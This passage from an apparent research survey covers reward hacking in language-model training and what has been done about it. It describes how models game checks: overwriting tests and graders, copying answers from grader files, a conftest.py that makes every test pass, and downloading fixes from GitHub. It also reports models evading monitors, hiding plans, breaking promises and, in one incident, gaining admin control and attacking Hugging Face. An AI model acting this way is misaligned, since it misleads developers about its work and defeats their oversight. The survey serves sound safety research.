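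These results are consistent with the main danger being a single behaviour that earns reward on many tasks. A bug that three tests miss on one task is little help on the next, whereas writing "python" worked on every sum. Access to the scoring program is especially risky for the same reason. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the model could overwrite its evaluator and ended up hacking 99.9% of the time while solving 1.2% of the problems. In another run, 94% of a model's answers became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted.

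A model also has to find the hack. In another experiment covered in *Checking the Checkers*, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Another two of six learned to do so within 100 steps, and with worse results, after imitating example answers, only 1.2% of which contained the hack.

### How common is cheating in tests?

A model's score changes the model in training, but not in a test. METR, which evaluates frontier models, noted that models get no reward for scoring well on its tasks, so cheating there is evidence of a habit learned earlier. Tests can measure how strong that habit is, but not how often a verifier accepted cheats during training.

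There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to exploit the programs that check their answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This is only one pair of models, and they may also differ in other relevant ways.

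Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software and research tasks. Hacking was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, and the tasks may also have been harder.

The model often seemed to know that it was cheating. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for different instructions on another task. The original prompt and a version that added "Please do not cheat" each led to hacking in 80% of 20 runs.

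Rogero also cites METR's risk report for February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes it easier to measure how often models cheat. The researchers changed tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to report that 7 isn't prime. They told models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. A program that follows the instructions fails the changed tests, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate.

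When one test in each task was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the software tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied tricks, such as counting how often the tests had called a function and changing the function's output based on that count.

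The prompt's wording made a large difference here, unlike in METR's test of o3. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. It is therefore hard to treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where each task has rules about which systems a model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. One task was impossible because of a set-up error, and a model working on it tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the language model that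 reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts.

Attempts to exploit a verifier don't always succeed. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), 13.8% of 1,300 runs on very long software tasks included an attempted exploit, and 10.2% ended with the agent submitting a clear bypass of the verifier. None of the bypasses the researchers identified earned reward, although their audit could only find exploits that left traces.

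*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model it tested tried to find answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. The models kept searching even though the researchers had closed off the leaks. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut learned in training environments that did leak answers. That would fit the GRPO example, where a cheat is reinforced most on tasks that no honest attempt solves, but the researchers didn't observe the models' training. They also didn't test any GPT or Qwen models.

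These figures can't be averaged into one rate of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* counts successes on tasks with no honest solution, while *SWE-Marathon* separates attempts from successes. NIST counts any solution the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not the model broke a stated rule.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on this, partly because they measure different things. The table includes a report from Cursor, a coding-tool company, as summarised by Rogero.

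| Source | What it measured | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one |
| Cursor, cited by Rogero | Reward hacking on coding benchmarks | Generally hacked more, except for GPT models |
| AISI | Attempts to break the rules of hacking tasks | No clear trend |
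| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden test results | Had smaller gaps |

Zhao and colleagues measured much more than cheating, although their result looks like the clearest contradiction. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features that the instructions required. They defined the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

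Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. When the researchers read the code, they found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A weak programmer trying to do the job properly could produce the same gap, so the result doesn't show that stronger models are less willing to cheat.

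Very small models may lack the ability to cheat well. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with an exploitable reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked 8% of the time, while the lowest rate among the larger instruction-tuned models was 48%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the sufficiency verifier did not clearly harm one weak model until that model had received more initial training.

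Among frontier models, the developer's training methods seem to affect cheating more than general ability does. AISI concluded this from its own results, and the exceptions for Claude in one study and GPT in another also suggest it. But good results for one model don't guarantee the same for its successors. Rogero reports that in METR's 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its main set of software tasks.

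Capability also affects which tasks a model is likely to cheat on. A stronger model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so it may cheat less on that set even if it is just as likely to cheat when it can't solve a task. *ImpossibleBench* removes this effect by making every task impossible to solve honestly. Developers also tend to remove it over time by moving to harder tasks as models improve. In a benchmark that Rogero cites, some models that didn't hack on standard tasks did hack on harder versions of them.

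## How well have fixes for verifier exploits worked so far?

The most direct way to stop a model from exploiting a verifier is environment hardening, changing a task or its grader so that a known shortcut no longer works. Developers can also penalise the model for taking shortcuts, or discard the attempts that used them. If some cheating gets through, they can try to limit what the model learns from it.

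### Hardening the environment

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how much fairly ordinary precautions help. Each task in the benchmark takes several steps, such as cleaning a dataset and then training a model on it, and can be solved honestly. The study tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, whose rates of cheating were very different.

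In one task, the model had to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight commands. In one run, o3 listed the files in its workspace, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two commands.

The baseline environment followed common practice, with grading scripts and related files in the same workspace as the task. Thaman then added four defences, first separately and then together:

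- Reduced file access removes the grader's files from the workspace.
- Stricter boundaries put the grader outside the model's reach and make it reject any output that isn't in exactly the right format.
- Step verification recomputes intermediate results, so the model can't invent them.
- Randomised outputs give files new names in each run, or require the model to pass along a code that changes every time.

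| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% | – |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Stricter boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% with all four defences. Once the grader's index was gone, o3 solved the log task legitimately.

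The defences seem to block mostly different exploits. If each had removed the same share of the exploits left by the others as it did when used alone, the four together would have cut the rate to 1.3%. The rate actually fell to 0.8%.

A fixed set of rules counted the exploits by checking each run's log. A manual check of 100 runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But the rules cover only known kinds of exploit, so they could miss a new kind.

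The models also didn't train in the hardened environment, so it gave them fewer chances to cheat without changing their tendency to do so. To test how that tendency depends on difficulty, Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory but the same shortcuts. Every model cheated more on the harder versions, where honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks.

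| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but rates rose for all 13 models. This would be expected if training reinforces cheating most on tasks that honest attempts rarely solve, as it does under GRPO. Developers therefore can't use a near-zero rate on easy tasks to infer the rate on hard ones.

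### Why one patch is seldom enough

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put patches through a harder test by attacking the patched versions again. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then write an exploit that scores as highly as possible without doing any of the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

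SWE-bench restores the original test files before running them, but it leaves other files that the agent has created. The test runner automatically loads a file called conftest.py, so an agent can create one with nine lines of code that change every result to a pass.

A second coding agent then patched each benchmark, and the patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when the researchers ran BenchJack again, the share of tasks it could hack had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. The others tended to have riskier designs. For example, if the agent and the evaluator run in the same process, a patch to the code doesn't separate them, and the next exploit bypasses the patch.

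Three rounds of attack and repair brought the hackable share below 10% on all four sturdier benchmarks and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that one particular attacker found nothing more, and the attacker and defender both ran on Claude Code. Still, the experiment shows that testing a patch only against the exploit that prompted it is misleading.

Some fixes have worked, at least for the length of an experiment. *Gaia2* (2026) introduced another benchmark for AI agents, and the researchers used its verifier as a training reward. The agent learned to fill its outputs with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a general check on output style, and the hacking didn't return in later runs.

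*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an exploit that Alibaba's Qwen team encountered while training models to build web pages. Judges that looked only at the code and screenshots gave higher scores to ever longer code, much as reward models had done with long answers. The team built a new judge that opens each page in a browser, clicks and types as a user would, and scores what happens. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and test scores were higher.

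Software repair tasks have been harder to secure. Developers build them from real bug fixes, so the solution usually exists somewhere, often in the project's Git history, which records its past versions. The Qwen team removed the parts of that history that revealed the solution, but the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says many new exploits appeared in the later stages of training. Models reconnected the project to GitHub, the site that hosts it, or downloaded its history with other commands.

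The team responded with a blocker that rejects any command containing both a link to the repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", with a message explaining what the model isn't allowed to do. Manual inspection of runs then showed that the hacking had effectively stopped.

*The Verification Horizon*, which the same team published a few months later, is less optimistic. The team reviewed runs of another model, Qwen-Turbo, in a hardened environment where 60.0% of runs passed the tests. Searching the project's history no longer seemed to help, since runs that did so passed only 56.6% of the time. Runs that retrieved a copy of the solution from elsewhere were rare (4.3%), but they passed 72.3% of the time. These are only correlations, and the tasks may have differed in difficulty, but they suggest that hardening had dealt with the shortcuts the team knew about and missed some that the model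 found by searching.

Other developers have found similar leaks. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model copied working code out of a project's build folder, and the developers eventually removed build files, installed copies and duplicate source folders as well as the revealing project history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a leak that deleting the history wouldn't have prevented, in which an agent installed a published version of a testing tool and read its source code to look for a more recent fix.

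Rogero describes a 2026 case at OpenAI in which a failed patch had serious consequences. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and then to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training.

Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon after, they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to look for answers to their tests.

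The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. Results from a handful of models are too little evidence for a claim that broad. The *Gaia2* patch comes closest to a counterexample here, but it only had to hold up through some follow-up experiments.

### Penalising cheats or filtering them out

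*Steering RL Training* (2025) compared several ways of discouraging an exploit while leaving the loophole open. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems. A function named in the prompt, run_tests(), checked each solution. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so a solution could pass by defining one that did nothing.

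Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and after 200 steps it cheated on 79% of test problems.

The researchers then added a monitor to flag cheats during training. They tried penalties, which take points off flagged answers, and screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update so the model learns nothing from them. They ran each combination three times.

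A perfect monitor with access to the full set of correct tests reduced cheating to about zero with penalties and to 0.9% with screening. In both cases, the models solved more problems than models trained without any loophole.

Screening left a little cheating because it let through answers that solved the problem correctly but also redefined run_tests(). These didn't count as cheating, so the model kept learning to overwrite the tests. Penalties didn't have this problem, perhaps because pushing the model away from cheating also pushes it away from habits that go with cheating.

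The researchers also tested two monitors that make mistakes, as real ones do. One was a probe that read the model's internal activations, and the other was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge. The judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught roughly 85–95% of the cheats, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but when the researchers used it for screening, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screened runs and one penalised run.

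Some arithmetic explains the failure with penalties. Passing the tests earned 3 points, correct formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that caught 90% of cheats, the average cheat earned:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more on average when the model couldn't solve a problem. In general, if passing earns R and the monitor catches a share c of the cheats, the penalty must exceed R/c, which here is about 3.3. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

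A bigger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake. Models trained with less accurate monitors generally coded worse. When monitors were equally accurate, models trained with penalties solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than those trained with screening.

Screening can leave a model with too few answers to learn from. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the answers, so any cheat it missed had a large effect on the model.

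There were also signs that models learned to get past the monitors. The judge was much worse at classifying long answers, and in one run that ended in cheating, the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens. The researchers had too few runs to be sure that this was evasion.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested a method that falls between these two. The method adjusts each answer's advantage in GRPO, as part of an approach that works with the network's internal representations. The better of two versions cut cheating sharply, from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in an 8-billion-parameter model, but both models still cheated on about one problem in six.

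The Qwen team used penalties when training on real software projects. Its monitor checks the model's actions in each run, including commands, network use and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. The model loses reward when a run matches a pattern. Periodically during training, another agent reviews recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

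| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Used a flagged shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

If the monitor's flags are right, honest solutions rose by half with the monitor, even though the model's test score fell by nearly 8 points. But the same monitor was used both in training and to count the cheats, so any shortcut it missed would appear in the table as an honest solution.

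This monitor judges actions, which are harder for a model to hide than its written reasoning. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied monitors that read the reasoning instead. According to Rogero's summary of their work, building such a monitor into the reward can teach the model to hide its plans and keep cheating. Even if a model doesn't mention in its reasoning that it plans to fetch a fix from GitHub, it still has to run a command to do so.

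Developers can filter tasks as well as attempts. The Qwen team used a language-model agent to check whether each task had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the model couldn't see, and some tests required the output to contain a typo. Training on the tasks that passed this check improved results on two of the three SWE-bench versions and made little difference on the third. This filtering addresses tests that are wrong by accident, but it doesn't stop a model from cheating on a task with good tests.

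### Limiting what a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of a model learning to exploit the graders in coding environments. According to Rogero, the model also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

Ordinary RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, probably because RLHF examples tend to look like chats, so the model learned how to behave in chats. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought that RLHF had removed the behaviour entirely.

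Fixes applied earlier worked better. *Steering RL Training* notes that the Anthropic team reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour by penalising cheats during training, using a monitor that identified them without error. Developers rarely have a monitor that accurate.

Inoculation prompting doesn't need a monitor. Developers tell the model in its training prompt that exploiting the grader is fine, then remove that prompt after training. A model that cheats during training is therefore following its instructions, so rewarding the cheating doesn't also teach it to ignore what people want.

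Anthropic found that this reduced the spread of misbehaviour. But Rogero reports that nobody understands very well why it works, and that the researchers recommend it as one defence among several.

One limitation of inoculation prompting is that models can still cheat once the prompt is removed. *Steering RL Training* tested several inoculation prompts on its LeetCode problems. When the prompts were removed after training, some models seldom cheated, but others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding ability the most. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic measured whether cheating led to other kinds of misbehaviour, while this smaller study measured whether the cheating itself continued.

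The method also has a built-in drawback, since a model that spends its training cheating gets less practice at the task. Rogero also cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, which argues that common interventions can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model might then pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt happens to resemble its training.

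### How often do current models cheat?

Developers tend to combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell which ones helped. *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, added alignment examples before reinforcement learning, prepared the environments, screened them adversarially and audited runs throughout training.

The broadest current comparison of the results comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still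 using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, so rates can vary widely even within one company.

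The low rates are encouraging, especially because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in METR's tests as recently as June, so OpenAI may have made progress since then. But METR's tasks were different from Gray Swan's, and a model that behaves well on ordinary tasks may still cheat on harder ones, as the Claude models did in Thaman's experiments.

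### Do fewer cheats mean the model has a different aim?

A model might stop cheating because it now tries to do what its developers want, or because it has learned that graders punish cheating and still does whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader catches cheating.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model told to produce a random odd number answered 4 when stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

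Prompts like that one aren't a reliable test, because a model may not believe them. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

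grader gap = rate when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't − rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the developer, and zero for one that ignores both preferences.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the gaps stayed small.

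They also used the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
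|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that honesty would earn reward, the later version was more honest than the earlier one, and broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. A developer who had tested only that case would have concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after another group trained it to hack rewards. Its average gap rose from 33 points to 86. So the method detects a model with a known tendency to pursue reward, although the gap before that training was not negligible.

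None of this shows that a released model such as GPT-6.2 Astra behaves well only for the grader. The main results come from an older model without safety training, and the researchers planted the beliefs. But they argue that training against misbehaviour may only teach a model what graders reward, without changing what it pursues, and that warning applies to most of the fixes above. Penalties and hardening both work by changing what earns reward, so a low rate of cheating after either one doesn't show whether the model's aims have changed.

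There is also evidence that low rates of cheating can depend on what agents see their teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

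The effect carried over when agents started a different problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. For teams of agents, rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough, because other agents can learn from it if it stays in the record.

### Verifier fixes on the four tests

The fixes greatly reduced the symptom in most of the experiments. The main exception is inoculation prompting, which allows cheating during training and doesn't reliably stop it afterwards.

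The fixes generally didn't lower the quality of models' work, and they often improved it, because a model that can't cheat has to learn the task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the method that reduced cheating also raised the share of LeetCode problems that Qwen3-4B solved from 11.5% to 20.1%. Fixes that rely on inaccurate monitors are the exception, because they penalize or discard honest work.

The evidence on whether fixes hold up under stronger optimisation is mixed. When the Qwen team trained without its monitor, most solutions still passed the tests late in training, but the share of honest ones fell sharply. With the monitor, the share of honest solutions didn't collapse. But the team kept adding new shortcuts to the monitor's list during training, and its earlier attempts at hardening had also needed repairs in the later stages. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns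 unless evaluators keep developing it as models improve. The LeetCode experiments lasted only 200 steps, so they provide little evidence about long runs.

The fixes are weakest at preventing new exploits from replacing old ones. BenchJack found new exploits in most of the benchmarks after a patch, and models that were denied access to a project's history looked for the solution on GitHub. Penalties based on a model's written reasoning can teach it to cheat without saying so. Similarly, a developer who uses the same monitor to train a model and count its cheats can't rule out that the model has learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Detecting this would require checking a sample of the apparently honest solutions with another method, preferably one not used in training.

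## Does the earlier record predict what will happen with verifier exploits?

Preference-trained models earned higher rewards by padding their answers, adding formatting and flattering users. Developers reduced all three behaviors but didn't eliminate any of them, so the record can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast for verifier exploits.

### The argument in two forms

The hopeful argument goes like this:

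1. Preference-trained models exploited known biases in their rewards, such as length bias.
2. Developers reduced those biases enough to sell useful chatbots.
3. Verifier exploits are the same kind of problem, because in both cases a policy scores well on an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want.
4. Developers have similar tools for fixing verifier exploits, and at least as much reason to use them.
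5. So they will probably reduce verifier exploits enough to sell useful reasoning models.

The doubtful argument shares the premise about similarity:

1. Every fix for preference-trained models left part of the problem in place or made room for another.
2. Stronger optimisation tends to find whatever a fix has left.
3. Verifier exploits are the same kind of problem.
4. Developers are now optimising more capable models, and doing it harder.
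5. So later models will probably find exploits that today's fixes leave open.

Both conclusions could be true, because a coding assistant can be well worth its price and still cheat on one task in a hundred. The disagreement is over how much that cheating matters, and the history of chatbots provides little evidence about that.

The hopeful argument's second premise is weaker than it looks, because people preferred the outputs of RLHF models well before anyone had a good correction for length. The success of chatbots is therefore only partly evidence that developers fixed padding, since it also shows that users will put up with it.

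The doubtful argument has a gap in its second premise. Most experiments on preference-trained models used fairly light optimisation, so they seldom tested the effects of stronger optimisation. In one exception, the benefit of swapping answers between prompts grew as selection became stronger.

### Who relies on which argument

Nathan Lambert, the author of the RLHF textbook, compared the two periods in April 2025 in *OpenAI's o3*, a post on Interconnects, his newsletter. He wrote that over-optimisation happens when the optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from, and he divided its history into three eras:

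| Era | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for control | Brittle simulators and unrealistic tasks | A simulated cheetah cartwheeled instead of running |
| RLHF | Bad reward functions | Models repeated random tokens and gibberish |
| RLVR | None given | Models became more effective but stranger, with odd language and invented actions |

Lambert was confident that "more complex training processes" could mitigate the newest form of reward hacking. He expected the mitigation to come later because companies were hurrying to release models.

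His example from the RLHF era is a complete breakdown, which a KL penalty or stopping training earlier can usually prevent. Padding and flattery were milder but lasted longer, so his confidence may rest on the case where fixes worked best. Later events partly support him, since developers did add monitors and reviews, and the best agents now seldom cheat on ordinary tasks. But 15 months after he wrote that nothing too alarming had happened yet, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

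A forum post from the same month, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, gives a reason for hope that doesn't depend on the earlier record. Companies have a strong incentive to fix reward hacking because it makes their models less usable and slows further reinforcement learning. But the incentive is strongest for cheating that customers notice. The post warns that a company might train away the visible hacks without checking whether hidden ones remain.

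In a September 2026 report published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Rogero concludes that no one has yet found a solution that holds up as capabilities grow rapidly, and that models often escalate when developers close off one way of cheating. The report's examples range from looking for leaked answers, to decoding a benchmark's source code, to working around blocks on GitHub, to attacking other companies' systems. They come from different models at different companies, so they are better evidence of a range of severity than of any one model escalating. Rogero also reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, which is a weaker claim than the doubtful argument requires.

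Alibaba's Qwen team is pessimistic about any single fix but more optimistic about continual repair. *The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched but an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Yet the team's monitor, which they kept updating, nearly eliminated the shortcuts it checked for.

The theory the team cites does not justify the word "inevitable". The proof by Skalse and colleagues shows that some policy would score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, but not that training will find that policy. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. But a verifier doesn't have to decide such a property for every program. It can reject whatever it can't check, though this means rejecting some honest work.

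The most general version of the sceptical argument comes from Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They treat padding, flattery and test tampering as results of one process, in which developers compress a rich goal into a simple score and then optimise hard against it. They add that repeated rounds of repair often leave the model and its evaluator with the same blind spots. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) accepts the framework but points out that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur, because a single score can rank the answers to a particular task perfectly. Hacking requires both a flaw in the score and an optimiser able to exploit it.

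### Ensembles and multiple verifiers

If the two problems are alike, the fixes should be alike too. The closest match to a reward ensemble is a set of verifiers that must all accept an answer before it earns a reward.

Take two verifiers that each miss 10% of cheats. If their misses are independent, 1% of cheats pass both. If they have the same blind spot, 10% pass both, and the second verifier adds nothing. For a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share is:

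0.1² + ρ · 0.1 · 0.9

The average correlation between judges' errors in Kohli's main experiment was 0.39, which would let 4.5% of cheats through.

Those are the rates before training, which then favours whatever passes. The table shows the share of cheats that pass if certain kinds always pass both verifiers and each round of training doubles the odds of those kinds relative to the others.

| Blind spots | Before training | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
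|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 24% | 91% |
| Correlated at 0.39 | 4.5% | 60% | 98% |
| Identical | 10% | 78% | 99% |

In this example, independent blind spots delay the problem by about three and a half rounds compared with identical ones, but they don't prevent it. They help more when the model never finds a cheat that passes both verifiers. If 2% of attempts are cheats, one that passes both turns up once in 500 attempts with identical blind spots and once in 5,000 with independent ones. With independent blind spots, a short run might not produce any, but a run of a million attempts would produce about 200.

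Random misses are less dangerous than consistent ones because a cheat that passes on one attempt may fail on the next. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model didn't learn to exploit a flaw when the exploit worked only half the time. A second verifier that makes unpredictable spot checks may therefore help more than another fixed verifier with the same error rate.

Shared errors are a problem for verifiers as well as reward ensembles, at least when the verifiers are language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

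However, verifiers can differ more than reward models do. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons all predict what the same raters preferred, whereas a test suite runs the code and a monitor checks which commands the model used to write it. If the model downloads a solution and copies it, the code can pass every test while the command log shows the download. Verifiers that check different things should miss fewer of the same exploits, though each extra verifier also rejects some honest solutions. If two verifiers each independently reject 5% of honest solutions, requiring both to accept a solution means rejecting nearly 10% of honest ones.

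### Length control and patches

Length control and patches for known exploits both depend on someone identifying the problem first. Both can also lead the policy to another unwanted behavior. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty led to overconfidence. Similarly, Qwen's models found other ways to access a project's history.

Patches for verifier exploits have fewer side effects than the earlier fixes. A correction for length can reduce the reward for a good, detailed answer. Deleting the grader's answer file completely removes the exploit of reading it and doesn't change the reward for honest work, which doesn't require the file.

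Some patches also prevent legitimate work. Blocking internet access stops a model from downloading a solution, but it also stops the model from reading online documentation, so the developer faces the same kind of trade-off as with length.

### Better data and better tests

Better preference data and better tests both improve the evidence behind the reward, but they can still contain their makers' mistakes. Raters under time pressure approved persuasive wrong answers, and test writers can misread a task. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when language models wrote tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

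Adding a good test has a more predictable effect than adding a good comparison, because the test catches the same bug every time, while the comparison only slightly changes a reward model's weights. Tests can also be cheap to repair. *Checking the Checkers* cites a system that fixed 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. In the Python tasks that Zhang studied, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the reward for wrong programs.

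This is hard to do for every task as new ones arrive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It stopped changing them for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configurations. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

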